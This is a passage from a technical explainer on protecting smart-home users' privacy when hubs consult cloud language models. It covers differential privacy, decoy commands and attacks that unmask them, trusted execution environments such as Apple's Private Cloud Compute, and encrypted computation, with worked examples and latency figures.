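The smaller ε is, the less the output depends on the real message. In the empty-house calculation, a locked front door multiplied the provider's odds by 6. With ε = 1, no single message could multiply the odds between two possibilities by more than e, or about 2.7.

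Adding noise works well for statistics because the errors largely cancel when millions of answers are averaged. A single command must be right the first time, and its error can't be averaged out. In a home with 140 possible actions, like the one used to explain Trail, a common method sends the true action with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 139), and otherwise sends one of the other 139 at random.

| ε | Most that one message can multiply the provider's odds | Chance that the right command arrives |
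|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 13% |
| 5 | 148 | 52% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 89% |

At ε = 7, hardly any protection remains, and one command in nine is still wrong. Repetition weakens the guarantee further, because the ε values of separate messages add up. Thirty bedtime commands at ε = 1 each give a total ε of 30, which puts no meaningful limit on what a provider can learn about the routine.

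PRISM adds noise only to the details it detects, so it can leave the rest of a sentence readable. It still did badly in Yuan and colleagues' tests, partly because details it failed to detect went out unchanged. Another reason is that the cloud model may calculate with the altered values. In their example with Alice, if noise turns her balance into $1,500 and her rent into $980, the model answers $520 instead of the correct $234. It doesn't call the subtraction tool, where the device could have restored the real values. Similarly, if the hub reported a 21-degree room as 17 and the user asked for two degrees more, the model might set the thermostat to 19 and cool the room.

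### How well people rewrite their own words

People rarely edit a spoken command before saying it, but hub owners write device names, script descriptions and instructions that the hub sends repeatedly. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge what a text reveals. They showed 240 US adults short, invented online comments, each of which let a language model infer one of eight personal attributes, such as occupation or place of birth. Participants spotted the attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. They recognized over 60% of the comments that revealed a location but only 21% of those that revealed an occupation.

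The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that finds and masks personal details, succeeded in 24% with placeholders and 12% with more general words, excluding the 22% of comments in which it detected nothing. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the writer was married.

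Most people paraphrased, which usually left the revealing fact in place. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deletion 63%, generalization 67% and deliberate vagueness 71%. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages can be used to compare the strategies but not to estimate how often each one works in general. Renaming "Mia's Night Light" to "Mia's sleepy lamp" doesn't improve an owner's privacy, but renaming it to "small lamp" does.

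### Where a household can install a filter

Few of these protections are used in commercial products. *Synthesizing Smart Home Privacy Protection Mechanisms Across Academic Proposals and Commercial Documentations* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 academic papers with the public documentation of 86 smart-home devices. Ten papers proposed differential privacy or similar techniques, but no manufacturer mentioned them. Of the 86 devices, 66 relied on the cloud for processing, 11 documented purely local processing, and 85 required an account.

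Researchers and manufacturers also concentrate on different stages of data handling. The documentation of 69 devices covered deletion, compared with only 35 of the papers, whereas 108 papers dealt with data in transmission. Manufacturers thus mostly offer control over data they already have. One exception is that seven devices let users mark parts of a camera's view that it must not record. Only three of the papers reported a field study, and 65 did not address cost. Zhang and colleagues examined the devices' documentation and not the devices, so they could have missed protections that manufacturers use but don't advertise.

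On a home hub, the owner can add a filter without waiting for a manufacturer. Home Assistant lets developers replace its built-in interface for language models with one that has its own prompt and tools. The new interface could swap names for placeholders, round temperatures and leave out the live-context tool. It could also run a masking step like PAAC's, or the rewriting step in PrivShield, HomeLLaMA's protection for cloud requests. Home Assistant also supports LiteLLM proxies, which relay requests between the hub and the model company and could hold the filter instead. If someone else runs the proxy, they can read every prompt too. Either way, the owner needs some programming skill, and a mistake in the filter could send a command to the wrong device.

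Users of a platform assistant can't edit the prompt before it reaches the model, because the company assembles it on its own servers. They can only unlink devices, give them plainer names and change the company's settings. Someone who has both a Home Assistant hub and an Alexa speaker has slightly more control, because the hub keeps a separate list of the devices it exposes to Alexa and can hide the others from Amazon. The hub can't filter what people say to the speaker or stop reports from devices linked directly to Alexa.

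## Hiding real commands among decoys

An owner who controls what a home hub sends can hide a real command among decoys, which are false commands sent with it so that the provider cannot tell which is real. The cloud model answers every command, and software at home keeps only the answer to the real one. The real command keeps its meaning, so the model doesn't have to work around missing details as it does after redaction. Users of a platform assistant can't add decoys this way, because they would have to speak them aloud and the assistant would carry them out.

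PrivShield, the part of HomeLLaMA that protects requests to the cloud, hides real commands among decoys. For a single command, this works about as well as is mathematically possible for decoys. But households repeat commands, which can undo most of the protection within a few days.

### How PrivShield sends a command

PrivShield starts when the user rejects the local model's plan and agrees to consult the cloud. In an example from Huang and colleagues, someone says "Let the party begin" and the local model offers only to turn on the lights and adjust the temperature. The rejected request then goes through five steps:

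1. The local model removes names, places and other personal details, and rewrites the command in a short, formal style. "Mia kept me up again, I could really do with a coffee" might become "Give me a cup of coffee."
2. The local model writes N decoys. Its instructions call for smart-home commands that are unrelated to the real one.
3. PrivShield numbers all N + 1 commands, shuffles them, and records the real command's number at home.
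4. The cloud model receives the whole list as one query and writes a plan for every command, naming any device that might be relevant.
5. PrivShield picks out the plan with the recorded number. The local model uses it as advice to write a new plan for this particular home, which the user can again accept or reject.

The rewriting in step 1 also makes the real command harder to spot, because the same local model has then worded every command. Without the rewriting, the user's slang and half-finished phrases would stand out among the machine-written decoys.

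HomeLLaMA doesn't send the cloud model the home's device list, device states or user preferences, so the decoys only have to hide what the user wants. The cloud model has no tools and returns written advice, so a decoy never operates a device. Decoys would be much harder to use on a hub that gives the cloud model tools. To carry out a decoy, the model might call a tool to read the state of the front door. The hub would then have to invent a believable answer, keep it consistent in later rounds, and never act on any tool calls that follow.

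The value of the cloud model's advice is uncertain because HomeLLaMA's plan scores come from tests without cloud help. They don't measure how much a plan improves when a cloud model answers the request in a list of ten.

### Could an attacker find the real command?

To test PrivShield, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 play an honest-but-curious provider. Over as many as 25 rounds, GPT-4 received lists that each contained one genuine command among decoys. The researchers told it that human commands may differ from machine-written ones and instructed it to look for patterns as it saw more lists. The genuine commands came from the 100 IFTTT commands that the researchers also used to score plans. Three local models, with about 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, wrote the decoys in turn.

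The journal version of the paper added another attacker, a classifier designed to detect machine-written text. The researchers had trained it further on the same collection of commands, which should have helped it.

If a real command is hidden among N decoys, an attacker who picks one at random is right with probability 1/(N + 1). Even well-made decoys cannot lower the attack success rate below that, so it is the right baseline for the measured rates.

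| Decoys (N) | Pure guessing | Measured attack success rate | Tokens per request | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 33.2 | 1.2 seconds |
| 2 | 33.3% | 35.6% | 91.6 | 3.3 seconds |
| 4 | 20.0% | 22.3% | 167.1 | 6.1 seconds |
| 9 | 10.0% | 11.4% | 374.5 | 11.3 seconds |

The attacker did at most 2.3 percentage points better than guessing, a gap that chance alone could produce in averages over 100 commands. Huang and colleagues also tried 19 decoys, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time, but they show that result only in a graph. Larger local models wrote decoys that were harder to tell from the real command.

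The provider still learns something even if it has a low success rate at identifying the real command. With two decoys, it knows that the household wanted one of three things, and it picks the right one more than a third of the time.

The researchers also found that extra rounds did not help the attacker. However, their genuine commands were benchmark items on many subjects, originally set up by many people, so knowing the real command in one round would give an attacker no clue about later rounds, except perhaps the local model's writing style. The test therefore suggests that GPT-4 did not learn to recognise that style, but it could not show whether GPT-4 would learn one family's habits.

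### Using the cloud less often

Huang and colleagues argue that a household's overall protection improves with time, and express this as a formula:

SR_h = ε × SR_p

SR_p is the attack success rate for commands that go through PrivShield, ε is the share of all commands that do, and SR_h is the success rate across all the household's commands. (This ε is unrelated to the ε in differential privacy.) With nine decoys, SR_p is 11.4%, so if the household sends one command in five to the cloud, SR_h is 0.2 × 11.4%, or about 2.3%.

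Participants had almost stopped using the cloud by the end of the 25-day trial, so ε can become very small. If ε fell to 2%, SR_h would be about 0.2%.

SR_h averages over all commands, including those that never left the home. The few commands sent to the cloud are no better hidden than before, and the attacker still identifies 11.4% of them. They are also likely to be unusual, because a small model handles unusual requests badly, and an unusual request can disclose more than a request to turn on a light.

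Using the cloud less also helps hide habits. If HomeLLaMA can reuse a plan the user has accepted, a nightly request goes to the cloud once or twice and is then handled at home, so the provider doesn't see it often enough to recognise the routine. A hub that sent every difficult request to the cloud with decoys, and never reused plans, would lack this protection.

### The same command every night

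The following is an analysis of an attack, not an experiment. Suppose a hub sends a cloud model the command "Prepare the house for sleep" every night, in a list with nine new decoys chosen at random from 500 possible commands. The provider knows from the account that all the lists come from one home.

On the first night, the provider sees ten candidates. On the second night it gets another list and keeps only the commands that appear on both. The real command is always among them. Each of the nine decoys from the first night has a chance of 9/500, or 1.8%, of appearing again, so the expected number of false candidates that survive is 9 × 9/500 = 0.16. For N decoys drawn from M possibilities, the expected number after k nights is:

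N × (N/M)^(k − 1)

| Decoys per night | False candidates after one night | After two nights | After three nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 19 | 19 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

With nine decoys, the real command is the only one on every night's list after two nights about 85% of the time, and almost always after three. Increasing the decoys from 9 to 19 would roughly double the cost of each request but delay the provider in identifying the command by less than one night. Huang and colleagues suggest using more decoys to counter a stronger attacker, which makes sense for a single list but does little when the command is repeated.

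The provider can identify a real command even if the household doesn't send it every night, by counting how often each command appears. Suppose the household sends the bedtime command on ten nights out of fourteen and a different command on the other four. Each of the 500 possible decoys would appear 0.25 times on average, and the chance that any of them appears five times or more is below one in 500. A command that appears ten times is therefore almost certainly real.

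Assuming that decoys are drawn evenly from 500 possibilities makes the provider's attack look easier. A small language model given the same instruction every night will probably repeat some decoys often. If it effectively chose from only 50 commands, about 1.6 false candidates would survive the second night, 0.3 the third and 0.05 the fourth, so the attack would take a day or two longer. However, Huang and colleagues have published both the model and its instructions, so a provider could run them a thousand times, find out which decoys come up most often, and give those less weight.

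### The older lesson of decoy web searches

People have tried to hide web searches among decoys for much longer, and attackers have had time to respond. TrackMeNot, a free Firefox extension, sends invented searches in the background to keep search engines from building an accurate profile of the user. It appeared in August 2006, and Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) reported more than 350,000 downloads. In *TrackMeNot*, Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011) wrote that the extension's release followed AOL's disclosure of 650,000 users' searches, and conceded that the early versions were simple in design and gave no strong guarantee of privacy.

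TrackMeNot takes its first decoys from news feeds and popular searches. It then replaces some of them with phrases from the search engine's result pages, so the decoys gradually move closer to the user's interests. It also imitates a user by clicking on results and sending related searches in quick succession.

Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested TrackMeNot's decoy searches against a search engine that only observes searches, much like an honest-but-curious provider. They chose 60 users from the AOL data and treated two months of each person's searches as history that the engine already had. They mixed the third month with decoys and used ordinary machine-learning classifiers to separate the two. The classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The share of real searches identified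 ranged from under 10% to 100% across users.

An attacker may not need the user's history. Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, grouped searches by meaning and could pick out a substantial share of the real ones.

PrivShield most closely resembles GooPIR, which combines the real search with several false ones in a single query. Each false search has as many words as the real one, and the words are about equally common. GooPIR was designed to resist an attacker who knows nothing about the user and can only guess. *SimAttack* (2016) instead compares each search in the query with the user's past searches and picks the most similar one as the real search.

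| False searches | Pure guessing | Real searches that SimAttack identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.2% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 50.6% |
| 7, with only 5% of the user's history | 12.5% | 19.3% |

Adding six more false searches lowered the attacker's success rate by less than ten percentage points, while removing most of the search history lowered it by more than thirty. A household that turns on decoys after a year of using a cloud model openly would be at a disadvantage, because the provider may already have a record of what the household normally asks. The users studied were unusually active searchers, so a typical person's searches would be harder to identify.

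SimAttack also did better against TrackMeNot when the attacker knew which news feeds the decoys came from and used them to generate sample decoys for comparison. It then identified 45.3% of the real searches, up from 36.8%, and 87.1% of its picks were correct, up from 62.4%. A provider that ran PrivShield's published model to collect sample decoys would be using the same method.

In *OB-PWS*, Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz (2012) analysed six systems of this kind and found weaknesses in their designs. Some developers have replied that they mean to protest against mass data collection more than to protect each user robustly, as Houssiau and colleagues (2023) recount in *Web Privacy*. Decoys may serve that purpose by making large collections of data less reliable, but that does little for a family that wants to hide when it goes to bed.

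People search the web for new things all the time but ask for the same lights and temperatures every day, so a short history of home commands discloses more than a short history of searches. However, different households ask for similar things, so it is easier to write a decoy command that a real family might have said. A search for an unusual illness or a relative's name is much harder to hide among news headlines.

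### Rewording, fixed decoys and false routines

PrivShield already rewords each command, so "Prepare the house for sleep" might become "Set the home to night mode" the next night. This defeats a provider that compares text word for word, but a language model can easily recognise that the two commands mean the same thing. Rewording still forces the provider to match commands by broader categories. If it sorts commands into 100 groups by meaning and treats each decoy as falling into a random group, about 0.8 false candidates remain after the second night and 0.07 after the third, compared with 0.16 and 0.003 when it could match commands exactly. Rewording therefore delays identification of the real command by roughly one night.

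A better defence is for the hub to store nine decoys when it first sends the bedtime command and send the same nine with it from then on. The lists would then always match, so comparing them would never narrow down the ten candidates. This requires software in the home to recognise that "I'm off to bed" and "Time to turn in" are the same request. If the software fails once and the hub draws new decoys, the provider can probably find the real command by comparing the two lists.

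Fixed decoys also create a new identifier, because ten sentences that always appear together are probably unique to one household. A provider could use them to recognise the home after the owner opens a new account. The provider can also check which of the ten sentences makes sense as a nightly habit. Few families let guests in at 22:40 every night, so a decoy like "Let the guests in" stops being plausible after a week.

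The decoys would therefore have to form believable routines. A hub could invent a person who works nights. At 22:40, when the household sends a command about going to bed, the hub also sends a decoy command to turn on the porch light and warm the car. At 6:30, when the household starts the coffee machine, the hub sends a decoy command to darken the bedroom. A provider that saw only these commands could not tell whether the real person sleeps at night or works nights.

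Maintaining nine such lives would be difficult, because every list has to contain a sensible command for each invented person whenever the real person speaks. If the real person asked for a warmer living room at 15:00, the invented night worker would need a reason to be awake. The routines would also have to account for weekends, holidays and illness, and any inconsistency would help the provider rule that person out. Language models can write coherent daily schedules, as the forecasting experiments showed, but Huang and colleagues did not test false routines or fixed decoys.

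### Delay and the time of sending

Each decoy adds about 38 tokens and 1.1 seconds to a request. The tokens matter little, because even the 374.5 for nine decoys are a small fraction of what a hub sends when it includes a long device list. The delay matters more, because the 11.3-second wait with nine decoys comes after the user has already waited for the local plan, rejected it and approved the cloud request. If the same rate held for 19 decoys, the wait would be about 22 seconds. The hub could shorten this by writing decoys in advance, while the local model is idle, but the cloud model would still have to write a plan for each one.

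Adding decoys does not hide when the list arrives. A list that arrives at 22:40 shows that somebody is probably at home and awake. Because PrivShield runs only after the user has rejected a local plan, the list's arrival also shows that the household wanted something the small model could not provide.

The time of a command also helps the provider pick it out from the decoys. Suppose that at 22:40 a bedtime command is 20 times as likely as each of nine decoys, such as one about watering the lawn. Even without any history, the provider can then give the bedtime command a probability of 20/(20 + 9), or 69%. The instructions Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 contain no times, so their 11.4% probably understates what a provider that knows the time could do. Choosing decoys that suit the hour would reduce this advantage.

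To hide when people give commands, the hub would have to send lists even when nobody has asked for anything. TrackMeNot sends decoy searches this way, at a rate the user can set between one an hour and ten a minute. If a hub sent a list every 15 minutes, day and night, and held real requests until the next one was due, the arrival times would reveal nothing. The hub would send 96 lists and about 36,000 tokens a day, and a real request would wait seven and a half minutes on average. People could accept that delay when planning next week's heating, but not when turning on a light.

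Decoys can also leave a false record. Critics of TrackMeNot worried that it might search for bombs or drugs on the user's behalf. A smart-home equivalent would be a decoy such as "Turn the heating down, we're away until Sunday", which would stay in the provider's logs as long as the real command. Anyone who later obtained the logs could read it.

### Adding noise inside a prompt

*SharedRequest* (2026) describes a system for general use of language models. Its simplest version makes decoys by keeping the user's instruction and changing only the private details. For example, a hub could request a heating plan for a household that rises at 5:15 and send several copies of the request with other times. This hides the real time but not the subject, and each copy adds to the cost. If a prompt contains several private details, the user's device must also do more work to create believable combinations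 of them.

*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) puts real and false details into a single prompt, then removes the effect of the false ones from the answer. For example, when a user with depression is looking for a therapist, PromptPET keeps the word "therapist", picks another medical service at random, such as a dentist, and adds a matching request for it. A fixed template tells the chatbot to answer the two requests separately. Ordinary code on the user's computer then deletes the part about the dentist, and it recovered the right answer in 97.6% of cases. An error would give a chatbot user a confusing reply, but a smart-home hub that turned answers directly into actions could carry out a decoy command.

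The researchers compared this noise with three other treatments, using 2,182 real chatbot prompts that contained sensitive details. GPT-4.1 simulated the provider by building an advertising profile from each prompt. The privacy score measures how far the profile differs from the one based on the original prompt, and the usefulness score measures how much of the original answer remains. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

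| Treatment of every sensitive detail | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete it | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Make it more general | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replace it with a similar false detail | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Keep it and add noise | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Let PromptPET choose among the four | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Noise did best because it left the real detail in the prompt for the chatbot to use. PromptPET chose noise for 84.8% of details, so its results are almost the same as those for noise alone. The provider still recovered most of the profile in 17.5% of prompts, usually from the words around the details PromptPET had changed.

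When the profile contains both the true label and a false one of the same kind, the privacy score averages them, so the prompt counts as more private even though the provider still holds the true label. Huang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could pick out the real request, which is a harder test for the defence. PromptPET's scores are weak evidence of how it would do on that test.

PromptPET also has PrivShield's weakness over time. Because it picks the false detail at random, someone who asks about therapists three times might have a dentist, an optician and a physiotherapist as decoys, and only the therapist would recur. Yang and colleagues leave attacks that compare prompts over time to future work. They argue that the law is the main deterrent, because a company that deliberately undid its users' privacy tools could face liability and reputational damage. That may restrain a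 real company, but an honest-but-curious provider needs only to count how often each request appears in logs it already has, and nobody outside the company would see this.

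## Computing on data the provider cannot read or attribute

A provider can find a real command among decoys because it can read every list and knows which account sent it. A household could instead send its whole request, including the device list, in a form the provider can't read or by a route that hides the sender. Apple and Google already do some of this with protected processors and relays. Cryptographers can also compute directly on encrypted text, but their methods are still far too slow for commands like switching on a light.

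### Checking the software before sending the prompt

Encryption in transit leaves the key with the provider, but a trusted execution environment moves decryption into a protected area of a processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current servers. An Intel processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated in software, with keys that the data centre's operating system never holds. Nvidia's graphics chips, which run the model, extend the protection to their own memory and the links between chips. The protection covers the prompt, the model's intermediate results and the reply.

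This would achieve little if the software inside the protected area copied every prompt to a log. Remote attestation lets a phone or hub check which software is running before it sends anything:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its server software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a public encryption key that belongs to the software.
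3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the prompt with the public key, so only that software can decrypt it.
5. The software encrypts the answer for the phone and discards the prompt.

The phone could then send "I'm off to bed", the device list and the state of the front door together, and the company's staff would see only encrypted data. Users also no longer have to rely only on a contractual promise that their data will be deleted, because outsiders can inspect the published software to see whether it keeps anything.

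The protection slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) gives 4–8% for Nvidia's H100 chip, which would add at most 0.4 seconds to a five-second reply, but notes that nobody has measured the overhead comprehensively. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are all building services of this kind. However, according to Lin and colleagues, many data centres still run older chips without the necessary features.

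### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for it:

- Stateless computation: the servers use a request only to answer it, and keep nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technical design enforces the promises, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
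- No privileged runtime access: nobody at the company has a way into a running server, even to repair it.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the published software.

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chips. This means one company operates the machines and another writes the software. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, at least two independent chip vendors have to vouch for the software, so a flaw in one vendor's chips isn't enough to get unapproved software past an iPhone's checks.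 Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that the system discards user data at the end of a session and gives administrators no access to it, even in an emergency. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system but did not cover the underlying AMD platform or the phone apps (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025).

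At the time of the review, a phone relied on Google to check the server instead of comparing fingerprints itself. The phone encrypted its request with a public key built into its software, and Google's key store held the matching private key. The key store decrypted data only for a server that had passed a check by Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still expose the data, for example by having Borg Prime authorize an altered server that copied every request. They considered some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model. They also found that only Google, and auditors it admitted to its internal systems, could check the running software.

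Google has since addressed part of this. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and devices will be able to verify that software before sending personal data.

Google's Private AI Compute has until now erased all context after each task, so an assistant would have to receive a household's habits again every time it needed them. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a plan to store such context in an encrypted database for each user, with the keys only on the user's devices. A protected server would decrypt the data briefly, use it and encrypt it again. A history of bedtimes would be far safer stored this way than in an ordinary activity log. However, a server that opens the same database every night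 could link those nights to one user unless Google also hides which database a request opens.

### Do these systems cover home control?

Apple's smart-home features partly use this kind of computing. Cult of Mac reports that Apple's Home app writes descriptions of camera recordings and searches stored clips using models on the device and Private Cloud Compute. CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem* (2026) also lists more natural voice control through Siri and a new way to create automations. Apple has said that the rebuilt Siri runs on its devices and Private Cloud Compute, and that the cloud part handles demanding tasks such as using tools. A vague request like "I'm off to bed" would therefore probably go to Private Cloud Compute if the phone couldn't handle it, although Apple gives no example that involves controlling a home.

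Google's system does not appear to cover home control. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) names two features that use it, both on Pixel phones: Magic Cue, which offers suggestions, and Recorder, which summarizes transcripts. Google announced its home assistant separately, in *Gemini for Home*, as a replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Google's terms for Gemini for Home allow human review, which would be impossible if only the user could read the requests. Amazon also keeps readable text of Alexa requests.

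The owner of a home hub could rent a protected machine, such as one of Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs, and run an open model on it. The owner would have to set up the attestation check, since a hub that skipped it would be relying on the operator's word that the machine is protected.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections with equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), uses a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to record the data that passes through. Two other attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory.

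The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When Intel's protected software signs an attestation, it fills a table in memory, then looks up entries chosen by a secret number. The researchers recorded each entry's ciphertext as the software wrote the table. They matched later lookups to those entries to recover the secret number piece by piece, and eventually the signing key.

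Researchers who had obtained an attestation signing key could use it to sign a statement that any machine was a genuine protected one. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model service that still passed its checks. If a home assistant relied on such checks, the phone would accept the valid signature and send a bedtime request to a server whose operator could read it.

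The chip makers consider such attacks outside what their products protect against, and AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore advise users to make sure they trust their cloud operator, and some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the first confidential version of Google's AI chips, announced in November 2026, relies on fifth-generation AMD Epyc processors. TEE.fail extracted keys from a protected virtual machine on that generation.

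### Would an honest-but-curious operator attack its own servers?

An operator that forged an attestation would no longer be honest, because it would be lying about what its servers run. It is less clear whether an operator that recorded memory traffic would still be honest. Goldreich's semi-honest party may keep everything it receives, and an operator could argue that this includes the electrical signals in its own machines. But Chuang and colleagues also had to change the operating system so that the data they wanted was stored on the memory module they were monitoring. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also lists a compromised operating system kernel among the requirements. An operator that ran its servers as promised and only recorded memory traffic would learn much less.

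Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, which cheats when it expects to get away with it, fits this threat better. A household can't inspect a locked data centre, so the operator's risk of being caught comes from its own employees and auditors. Apple's arrangement with Google improves on this slightly, because Google would have to deceive another company that has a record of the hardware.

An honest-but-curious operator might instead watch how the protected software behaves. A language model reads memory in a predictable order as it writes each word, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* warns that someone sharing the machine may be able to observe this pattern. Researchers have used such patterns to extract secrets from older protected processors, but nobody has systematically studied what they reveal about a language model's prompts.

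### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware because the provider never decrypts the data. The household encrypts its data, the provider computes on it in encrypted form, and only the household can decrypt the result.

The Paillier scheme, from 1999, can illustrate the idea with small numbers. Suppose a household wants the provider to calculate 2 × 4 + 3 without learning the 4 or the 3, which might be the numbers of lights on upstairs and downstairs. The household's public key is 15, and its secret is that 15 = 3 × 5. It uses these factors to derive two numbers for decryption. The first is 8, which is (3 − 1) × (5 − 1). The second is 2, because 8 × 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. In the table, "mod" means the remainder after division.

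| Who | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Household encrypts 4, with random number 2 | (1 + 15 × 4) × 2¹⁵ mod 225 | 173 |
| Household encrypts 3, with random number 7 | (1 + 15 × 3) × 7¹⁵ mod 225 | 28 |
| Provider calculates with the encrypted numbers | 173² × 28 mod 225 | 112 |
| Household begins to decrypt | 112⁸ mod 225 | 196 |
| Household finishes | (196 − 1) / 15 = 13, then 13 × 2 mod 15 | 11 |

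The provider handled only 173, 28 and 112. Anyone could break this example by factoring 15, so real keys have hundreds of digits. Because encryption uses random numbers, encrypting 4 again would give a different result, so a provider can't recognize a repeated value.

Such a system passes Goldreich's test because the program S can imitate the household's message by encrypting a string of zeros of the same length, and nobody without the secret key can tell the two apart.

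Much of a language model's work consists of weighted sums like this one, with the model's parameters as the weights. But a model also multiplies encrypted numbers by one another, which Paillier's scheme can't do. Newer schemes can, but each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and the server eventually has to restore it through a slow step called bootstrapping. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), generating one token of text took 11,751 bootstraps. Reusing earlier results cut this to 1,072.

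### Splitting the calculation between companies

Secure multi-party computation splits data among several companies so that no single share reveals it. Suppose a household wants to triple a room temperature of 21 without showing it to anyone. It gives company A a random number, 68, and company B the number that brings the total to 21. That number is 53, because all sums keep only the remainder after division by 100, and 68 plus 53 is 121. Each share on its own is a random number, so neither company learns the temperature. Each company then triples its share. A gets 204, which becomes 4, and B gets 159, which becomes 59. The household adds these and gets 63.

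Multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work, because the companies have to exchange messages. Suppose they hold shares of x = 6 and y = 7. They also hold shares of two random numbers prepared beforehand, a = 3 and b = 5, and of their product, 15. The companies reveal x − a = 3 and y − b = 2 to each other, which discloses nothing about x or y because neither company knows a or b. They can then calculate shares of the answer:

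xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 15 + 15 + 6 + 6 = 42

Each multiplication requires fresh random numbers and another exchange of data, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a faster two-server method, reports traffic and single-use key sizes in gigabytes for one 128-token input.

The data stays private only if the companies do not combine their shares of it. Two honest companies would not combine them, but a household would have to find two willing to run its assistant together.

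### How long would an encrypted command take?

People expect a light to respond within a few seconds. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026) reports that Google updated Gemini to handle complex home commands faster, even though Gemini works with unencrypted data.

Recent research has made it possible to run large models under homomorphic encryption, but not quickly. *MOAI* (2026) ran BERT, an older model that classifies text but doesn't write replies. Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, entirely on the server, so the user could go offline after sending the prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Cachemir* (2026) both ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

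| System | Model | Task | Time on graphics chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MOAI* | BERT | Process up to 128 tokens | 2.36 minutes, averaged over a batch of 256 |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Process the prompt | 77 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Write each token of the reply | 9 minutes |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Process 128 tokens | 6.1 minutes |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Write each token of the reply | 1.61 minutes |

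A tool call to lock a door might take 20 tokens. At 1.61 minutes each, the model would need about 32 minutes to write it, plus the time to process the prompt. To finish in five seconds, it would have to run nearly 400 times faster. The average for *MOAI* also understates the time for a household, which sends one command at a time and can't fill a batch of 256.

Other systems gain speed by having computers exchange more data. Lin and colleagues report that BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation, took about 8 minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. *EncFormer* (2026) cut the data exchanged during the calculation by a factor of 1.4 to 30.4 compared with earlier combinations of the two methods.

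The fastest recent result comes from *CipherGenome* (2026), which uses a related kind of encryption for a model that processes genetic sequences. The model processed 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100 chips, but exchanged 8.94 MB of data per token. The total, about 9.2 GB, would take about 12 minutes to transfer over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The model also differs from a chatbot, so its speed may not apply to one.

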